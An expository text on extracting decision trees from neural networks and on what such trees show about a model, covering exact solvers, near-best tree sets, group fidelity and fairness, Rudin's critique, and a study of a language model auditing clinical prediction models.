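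Suppose a network approves when exactly one of two answers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is yes. They are independent, and each is yes half the time. The network does not use a third answer, *x*₃, but in the bank's data *x*₃ matches the network's label 60% of the time, whatever the values of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

A greedy method compares the three features one by one. Neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ alone helps predict the label, so a split on either gives a fidelity of 50%. A split on *x*₃ gives 60%, so the greedy method chooses it. The next split doesn't help, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are still useless on their own in either branch, and the five-node tree stays at 60%.

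The best five-node tree starts with *x*₁ and then tests *x*₂ on one branch. It is always right on that branch and right half the time on the other, which makes 75%. The difference grows with a slightly larger budget:

| Nodes | Best tree that starts with *x*₃ | Best tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |

The greedy five-node tree also misleads readers about the network, because its top split tests a feature that has no effect on any decision.

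Drawing artificial inputs doesn't solve the problem. If we draw each feature separately, as TREPAN does, *x*₃ matches the label only 50% of the time and loses its advantage. But then every feature looks useless, and testing one feature at a time gives no reason to prefer *x*₁ or *x*₂. Tests with several conditions can help. A three-node tree that tests "at least one of *x*₁ and *x*₂" matches the network 75% of the time, but TREPAN finds this test only if it happens to start from one of those two features.

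Looking ahead by one level is enough in this example. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduces SPLIT, which searches the top levels of the tree thoroughly and completes each candidate greedily. When SPLIT tries *x*₁ at the top, *x*₂ determines the label on each branch, so the greedy step splits on *x*₂. Trying *x*₃ at the top gives a less faithful tree. SPLIT therefore chooses *x*₁ and matches the network perfectly with seven nodes. The paper proves that SPLIT can outperform greedy methods by an arbitrarily large margin. It can still fail if a useful combination involves more features than its lookahead covers.

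### Proving that no tree is better

Given a sample labeled by the network, exact solvers find the best tree and prove it is the best. Most combine dynamic programming with branch and bound.

Dynamic programming treats the two branches of a tree as separate problems. Once we have chosen the top split, the best subtree for applicants with savings doesn't depend on the subtree we choose for those without. So the solver tries each feature at the top, finds the best subtree for each branch in the same way, and keeps the feature with the lowest total disagreement. If the budget limits the number of nodes, it also tries each way of dividing the remaining splits between the branches.

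The solver stores every answer because the same group of inputs comes up repeatedly. Applicants who have savings but no home form the same group whether the tree tests for savings or a home first. A tree can test five conditions in 120 orders, but the solver needs to process the resulting group only once.

Branch and bound skips trees that can't be more faithful than the best one found so far. Suppose that tree disagrees with the network on 60 of 1,000 sampled applicants. The solver then considers trees that first split on whether an applicant has savings, and finds that even the best subtree for applicants with savings disagrees with the network on 65 of them. It can drop all trees that start with this split without looking at the applicants who have no savings.

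A similar bound helps with numerical features, which have many possible thresholds. Suppose the best tree that splits at an income of 30,000 makes 80 errors. If we move the threshold past one applicant, only that applicant changes sides, so the minimum number of errors changes by at most one. So no threshold within 20 applicants of 30,000 can beat a tree with 60 errors. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to rule out ranges of thresholds at once.

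These techniques depend on scoring a leaf quickly. The lowest number of errors in a leaf is the number of inputs with the less common label. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) studies trees in which each leaf contains a statistical model of customers' choices. Scoring one of those leaves requires fitting its model first, which makes the usual methods much less efficient. In rule extraction, a leaf needs only a label, so it can still be scored quickly.

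Another approach is to write the whole problem as equations and give it to a general-purpose optimisation program. Vidal and Ferry present a version in which each sampled input is a unit of flow that enters the tree at the top and can leave only through a leaf that gives it the correct label. The tree with the greatest total flow is therefore the one with the fewest errors. They report that these optimisation programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.

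Depth is still the main obstacle. The SPLIT paper estimates that a full search for a tree of depth *d* over *k* yes/no features involves up to the order of (2*k*)ᵈ subproblems. With 100 features, that is 40,000 at depth two, 8 million at depth three and 320 billion at depth five. Storing answers for reuse reduces the depth-five figure to about 2.4 billion groups of inputs, even before bounds are used to narrow the search. SPLIT saves the most computation when it fully searches about half of the levels. Its running time grows linearly with the sample size, so it can use the large samples that come from querying the network.

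*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that stopping an exact dynamic-programming solver early often leaves a lopsided or unfinished tree, which may be less accurate than a greedy one. But a solver that tracks its bounds shows how much could still be gained, which a greedy method does not. If its best tree makes 60 errors on 1,000 inputs and it has proved that no tree makes fewer than 52, a better tree could lower the error rate on this sample by at most 0.8 percentage points.

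Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy trees. Those trees predicted true outcomes. The gains in fidelity could be larger when trees imitate a network, because the network's labels contain no noise for an optimal tree to fit. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, also expect exact algorithms to make trees more useful for describing complex models, although they note that practical methods are still mostly greedy.

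### Born-again trees

Exact search can also look for the smallest tree that matches a model on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) does this for random forests, which classify an input by a vote among many trees. Breiman and Shang used the name "born-again trees" in 1996 for single trees that approximate such a collection.

A forest is easier to copy than a network because its trees use a limited number of thresholds. Together, these thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest gives the same label to every input inside a box. The smallest matching tree needs no other thresholds. Let Φ(*R*) be the smallest depth of a tree that matches the forest throughout a region *R* made up of such boxes. If all the boxes in *R* have the same label, Φ(*R*) = 0. Otherwise,

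Φ(*R*) = 1 + min max{Φ(*R*₁), Φ(*R*₂)}

where the minimum is over all ways of cutting *R* into two parts, *R*₁ and *R*₂, at one of the thresholds.

Eight features with nine thresholds each give 55⁸ regions, or about 84 trillion. The algorithm avoids most of them because a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region containing it. As a cut moves to the right, the depth needed on the left therefore never decreases and the depth needed on the right never increases. The best cut is where the two depths are closest to equal, and the algorithm can find it by binary search instead of trying every threshold. This shortcut doesn't work for the number of leaves, which takes longer to minimise.

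Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three. They also tried a greedy version, which still matches the forest exactly but doesn't guarantee the smallest tree:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Seconds to find it | Extra leaves in the greedy tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 1,381 | 48% |
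| Criminal defendants | 47 | 37 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Credit risk | 47 | 39 | 0.23 | 2% |
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 0.01 | 11% |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 18 | 26% |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 | 29% |

The greedy version took 0.28 seconds on average and produced trees with 20% more leaves. Exact search made the most difference where the forest was hardest to describe.

Much of each exact tree describes inputs that may never occur. Vidal and colleagues took the trees with the smallest depth and removed every split that had no training examples on one side. The breast cancer tree shrank from 2,279 leaves to 36, and the average over all six datasets fell from 567 to 33. The pruned trees still agree with the forest on every training example, but they can differ elsewhere. Their average accuracy on new cases was 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forests. The smallest pruned trees averaged 13 leaves, or about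 25 nodes, so even these modest forests did not yield trees that fit a five-node budget.

The method doesn't apply directly to neural networks. A network with a sloping boundary has no finite list of thresholds that divides the input space into boxes with a single label each. Vidal and colleagues note that an exact match is typically unattainable for networks. The same recursion works if all features are yes/no, with one box for each possible input. A network with 20 features then takes about a million queries and has up to 3.5 billion regions, which is feasible with enough memory. With 100 features, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs to query.

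## What the selected tree tells about the network

Suppose an auditor finds that the most faithful five-node tree for a bank's network tests for a steady income and then for savings. The auditor would like to conclude that the network decides this way too, and people often read extracted trees like this. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) states the usual assumptions that features appearing high up or often in the tree are important to the model, and that features directly above and below one another may interact in the model.

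Besides high fidelity, this conclusion requires that no different tree fits about as well, that the tree's remaining disagreements with the network don't matter, and that a tree with the same labels as the network reaches them for the same reasons.

### Ties and near-best trees

For the majority network, three one-split trees tie at a fidelity of 75%. One tests for savings, one for a home and one for a clean payment record. The order of the columns in the data can determine which tree a program returns, and each tree would give the reader a different idea of which inputs the network uses.

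With a budget of five nodes, 27 trees tie. Between them they compute nine different functions:

| Rule | Versions | Trees per version | Total trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone who has one particular thing, such as savings | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Approve anyone who has both of two particular things | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Approve anyone who has at least one of two particular things | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Real data produces fewer exact ties, but no fewer near-ties. Leo Breiman named the existence of many nearly equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The near-best set, or Rashomon set, contains every model in the class that scores within a stated margin of the best. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed margin, while *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*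 (2025) uses a percentage of the best score. Both usually score a tree by its errors plus a penalty for each leaf. For example, if each leaf counts as 20 errors, a three-leaf tree that makes 60 errors on 1,000 inputs scores 120. If that is the best score, a 3% margin admits any tree that scores up to 123.6, including three-leaf trees with up to 63 errors and four-leaf trees with up to 43.

These papers study trees that predict real outcomes, but the same methods work if the network supplies the labels. In extraction, the sample's accuracy suggests a natural margin. The 19,600 queries calculated earlier for two-split trees measure every tree's fidelity to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The most faithful tree must then score within 4 points of the top score on the sample. Anything true of all trees within those 4 points is therefore true of the most faithful tree, even though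 the auditor can't tell which one it is.

With only two splits per tree, a computer can score every tree and keep the good ones. Larger trees require more efficient methods, since 20 yes/no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. TreeFARMS, an algorithm from 2022, uses branch and bound but discards a partial tree only if no completion of it can come within the margin. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* gives a faster, approximate version that first selects promising top levels and then uses TreeFARMS to find good subtrees below them.

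Both methods need yes/no features, so users usually replace each numerical feature with a few thresholds. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm that finds the exact set of near-best trees while using the order of the thresholds. The algorithm rules out ranges of nearby thresholds at once, as some exact solvers do when they look for a single best tree. On bicycle-hire data, it listed all near-best trees up to depth five in 23 minutes, while SORTeD took 24 hours and TreeFARMS didn't finish. On larger datasets even the new algorithm can take days, but its best approximate version found at least 94.5% of the near-best trees on each of 20 datasets.

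Heile and colleagues also found that using only a few thresholds can hide many near-best trees, some important features, and many of the cases on which near-best trees disagree. An auditor who tries only three income thresholds might therefore wrongly conclude that all near-best trees agree.

### Different trees for the same function

Some near-best trees compute the same function and differ only in the order of their tests. If a network approves exactly when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both yes, two five-node trees match it perfectly, one testing *x*₁ first and the other *x*₂. The order doesn't reflect anything in the network, which receives all its inputs at once and in which the two features play identical roles.

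The order still affects how important each feature seems. Gini importance, a common measure, credits a feature with the amount by which its splits reduce the mixing of labels. If a share *p* of the inputs at a node are labelled "yes", the mixing there is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and each is yes half the time. Then:

- Before any split, *p* = 1/4 and the mixing is 0.375.
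- A split on *x*₁ leaves half of the inputs with no mixing and half with *p* = 1/2. The average is 0.25, so *x*₁ gets a credit of 0.125.
- A split on *x*₂ removes all the remaining mixing, so *x*₂ gets a credit of 0.25.

By this measure, *x*₂ is twice as important as *x*₁, and in the other tree the reverse is true. A reader who instead treats the feature at the top as more important will draw the opposite conclusion from each tree.

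McTavish and colleagues counted such duplicates among near-best trees of depth three or less on four datasets:

| Dataset | Near-best trees | Without trees that have a useless last split | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon offers | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Duplicates make up about 80% to 92% of each set, but dozens to thousands of different functions remain.

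Counting how many near-best trees use a feature can be misleading, because a function that can be written as many different trees is counted many times. Of the 27 best trees for the majority network, 15 base their decision on a single feature, but this doesn't show that one feature is usually enough. Those 15 trees compute only three of the nine functions, and most are the same one-split trees with a useless split added. In an artificial example where McTavish and colleagues knew how important each of three features was, removing duplicates reduced the error in the importance estimates by 22% to 23%.

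To detect duplicates, they reduce each tree to the shortest list of conditions that lead to a "yes" and compare the lists. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that this can take exponential time for some trees. It can also report two equivalent trees as different if the program does not always choose the same list from several equally short ones. The paper proves that equivalence can be checked in polynomial time. One simple way is to pair each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other that has a different label, and check whether any input could reach both. The trees are equivalent if no input can. For the two drawings of "*x*₁ and *x*₂", this means checking four pairs of leaves.

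### Reporting what near-best trees share

The safest response to ties is to report only what all near-best trees have in common. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose this rule for statements about feature importance: "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, played identical roles. The average of the five networks' explanations ranked *x*₂ above *x*₁, but the second most accurate network ranked them the other way round. All five ranked both features above the other two, so the method reports that ranking and leaves *x*₁ and *x*₂ unranked relative to each other.

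We can apply the same rule to the full loan network from the first section, with all 32 inputs equally likely. Six five-node trees share the highest fidelity, 28/32. They compute three functions: approve applicants who have a steady income and savings, a steady income and a home, or a steady income and a clean record. The six trees have this in common:

- They reject everyone without a steady income.
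- They approve anyone who has a steady income and all three of the other things.
- They reject anyone who has none of those three.
- None of them tests whether the applicant applied online.

All of this is also true of the network. The trees agree with one another on 20 of the 32 inputs, and there they all match the network. An auditor could report that a steady income is necessary and that savings, a home and a clean record each help. From any single tree, only one of those three would have seemed to matter.

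The result depends on the margin. No other five-node tree scores above 24/32, so any margin below 12.5 percentage points gives the same six trees. At 12.5 points, the set also includes a single leaf labeled "reject" and a tree that approves anyone with savings and a home, even without an income, so the trees no longer agree that income is necessary.

This rule also addresses the instability of extraction. When researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, only about half of the corresponding tests matched. A report of what the near-best trees share would leave out tests that change from one run to the next. But all near-best trees can make the same mistake, so the auditor still has to check each shared statement by querying the network.

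### Small groups

Suppose a different network approves applicants with a steady income and savings, except in one district, where it rejects everyone. Half of all applicants have a steady income, 60% have savings and 10% live in the district, all independently. A tree that tests only for income and savings approves everyone in the district who has both, but agrees with the network about all other applicants. The people it wrongly approves make up 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3% of applicants, so the tree is 97% faithful even though it leaves out the district rule.

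Comparing near-best trees doesn't reveal any role the district plays in the network. A five-node tree that tests for the district has only one split left for income or savings, and its fidelity is at most 82%, compared with 73% for a single leaf. With any margin below 15 points, the near-best set contains only the two trees that express "income and savings", and neither tests for the district.

In general, if a tree disagrees with the network on a share *d* of all inputs and a group contains a share *q* of them, the tree can be wrong about at most *d*/*q* of the group, or all of it if *q* is no larger than *d*. The lowest possible fidelity within a group is therefore:

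| Group's share of inputs | Tree with 97% fidelity | Tree with 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 3% | 0% | 67% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured such differences in fidelity between groups defined by sex or race. It used data on incomes, bar exams, reoffending and deaths in intensive care, and tested four ways of explaining models, including simple models that imitate the whole classifier. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than the average. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the explanation reduced some of the gaps but didn't eliminate them.

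These gaps matter when an auditor uses a tree to judge whether a network treats groups equally. One common test, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that the model approves. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the tree's gap in approval rates differs from the network's by exactly the difference between the tree's average errors in the two groups, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong rejection as −1. For example:

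| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the network | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Wrongly approved by the tree | 2% | 8% | |
| Wrongly rejected by the tree | 3% | 0% | |
| Approved by the tree | 29% | 28% | 1 point |

The tree is 95% faithful for group A and 92% faithful for group B, but it shows only a tenth of the gap. Such omissions can also be deliberate, and using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair is called "fairwashing".

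An auditor can guard against some of these problems by reporting fidelity in more detail. Burger recommends keeping the overall figure but also examining any region that matters for how people will use the explanation. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define fidelity separately for each leaf in *REASONX*, a tool for asking questions about decision trees. TREPAN does much the same when it chooses which leaf to split. In the tree for income and savings, both "reject" leaves are 100% faithful, but the one "approve" leaf is 90% faithful, so the network rejects one in ten of the people whom the tree approves.

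That figure doesn't show who these people are. To find out, an auditor can search the applicants who reach the "approve" leaf for a feature that separates those the network approves from those it rejects. Here, one more split, on district, separates them perfectly. The auditor can also choose groups in advance that seem important and query the network about them, including groups too small to affect the overall score.

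### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Even a tree that makes no errors might not show why the network decides as it does. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not rely on explanations of this kind for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. A "black box" here is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

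The argument is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, we could use it instead of the black box. A simple model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and a judge or doctor doesn't know which cases those are. If they can't trust the explanation, it doesn't give them a reason to trust the black box.

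Rudin adds that two models can give nearly the same predictions using entirely different features. The main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) argues that this analysis was invalid because the simple model assumed that the score changes linearly with age.

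Fitting a straight line to age can produce a false effect of race. Suppose scores fall steeply through early adulthood and then level off. The line is then too low for the youngest defendants. If one racial group is younger on average, a term for race can correct part of this error, even if COMPAS never uses race. The model might then predict COMPAS scores well and still be wrong about what they depend on.

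A separate explanation also gives people two models to check for mistakes instead of one. Rudin would rather train a readable model from the start and denies that this usually reduces accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple methods often perform about as well as complicated ones. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to understand the models helped the researchers find errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that no one should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

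### Replies to Rudin

Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Rudin accepts that simple approximations can be useful and suggests calling them "summaries of predictions". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly compares them to the approximate models that scientists use. An expert who knows where such a model works can make reliable predictions with it, but it can mislead a member of the public who takes it for an account of how the system functions. An extracted tree, reported with its fidelity for each leaf and each important group, is such a summary, so a bank can't honestly present it to a rejected applicant as the reason for the decision.

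The objection that nobody knows which 10% of cases are wrong is weaker if people can query the network, because they can submit any case and check whether the network's label matches the tree's. Outsiders studying COMPAS could not do this.

Queries can also reveal when a tree relies on the wrong feature. Suppose a network uses only savings to make its decisions, and 98% of a bank's applicants have either both savings and a home or neither. A tree that tests for a home is 98% faithful on these applicants. If the auditor invents applicants who have savings but no home, the network approves them all and the tree rejects them all. Such rare inputs are useful because they separate features that usually occur together. The auditor should also limit the tree to features that the network receives. If race isn't among them, the tree can't use it to explain the network's decisions, although the tree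 may still miss a feature that stands in for race.

With enough such queries, an auditor can learn which inputs change the network's labels, but needs to study its weights to learn how it calculates the labels.

Many audits don't need that information. An auditor can query the network directly to find out whether a bank approves two groups at the same rate, or whether an applicant would have got the loan with a clean payment record, because both answers depend only on the network's decisions. A tree is useful for finding groups or features to ask about.

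Rudin's alternative also depends on finding a readable model that predicts well enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that such models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody fully understands it. In that case, the only option is a separate explanation. Vidal and Ferry note that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks. So whether to extract a tree or replace the network depends partly on how well each kind of model predicts, which the developer can test by training both.

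Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations in science, where researchers routinely learn from simplified models. Such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that researchers acknowledge the limits of the approximation and test the hypotheses on new evidence. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why the tests are necessary. Even if a network predicted outcomes perfectly and an explanation matched the network perfectly, the network might still not reach its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes. If a bank's network predicts repayment well and a faithful tree tests for home ownership, it doesn't follow that owning a home causes people to repay.

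### A blinded audit of clinical models

A study from November 2026 tested how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models. Four kinds of model, including neural networks, predicted either death within six months or death or dependency at six months from 25 facts about each patient. From each model the researchers made three copies and planted one flaw in each copy:

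- **A group with too low a risk.** The model underestimated the risk for a group defined by two or three conditions, which contained 6% to 13% of patients in the training data. For someone with a true prediction of 50%, the flaw lowered it to 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** For example, a symptom that normally raises the predicted risk lowered it instead.
- **An implausible step.** The predicted risk jumped up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

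The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It examined each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could run calculations and request predictions for any patients it invented, but it couldn't see the models' weights. The researchers fixed the rules for judging its answers before the audits began, and a program applied them.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. It found every underestimated group and every implausible step. The three failures all involved the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the language model listed the planted flaw first. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds of problem,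 so the study doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

The lists contained many other items. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something the model did, but the effect was below the researchers' threshold. The program could not find 15% of the reported problems in the model at all. The language model also listed more problems for the clean models (17 on average) than for the flawed ones (10). Because each reported problem is a specific claim about the model's predictions, a program can check it with further queries before a person spends time on it.

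The language model also wrote a formula to imitate each model. These formulas were more faithful than ones that the researchers fitted by a standard method, but about three times as long:

| | Language model | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the formula | 128 (median) | 42 |
| Average *R*², all 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Average *R*², neural networks | 0.941 | 0.925 |

Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician can't take in a formula of this length at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less faithful. Even the 42-term formula far exceeds a five-node budget. For finding faults, a short list of specific claims that anyone can check may be more useful than either formula or a small tree that describes the whole model. A tree with two splits can't represent an error that affects 6% of patients and depends on three conditions.

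Access to the weights made little difference. When the language model could read the weights of the two clean neural networks, its formulas had an average *R*² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query them.

The study is also relevant to Rudin's claim about accuracy. The clean models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, and logistic regression, the simplest of the four kinds, did slightly better than the neural networks (an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, against 0.791 and 0.789). Under Rudin's proposed rule, a hospital with these data would have no grounds for using the network.

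Finally, the researchers looked in the models for relationships that doctors would not expect, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships from the clean models held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. The formulas described the models accurately, but much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was noise.
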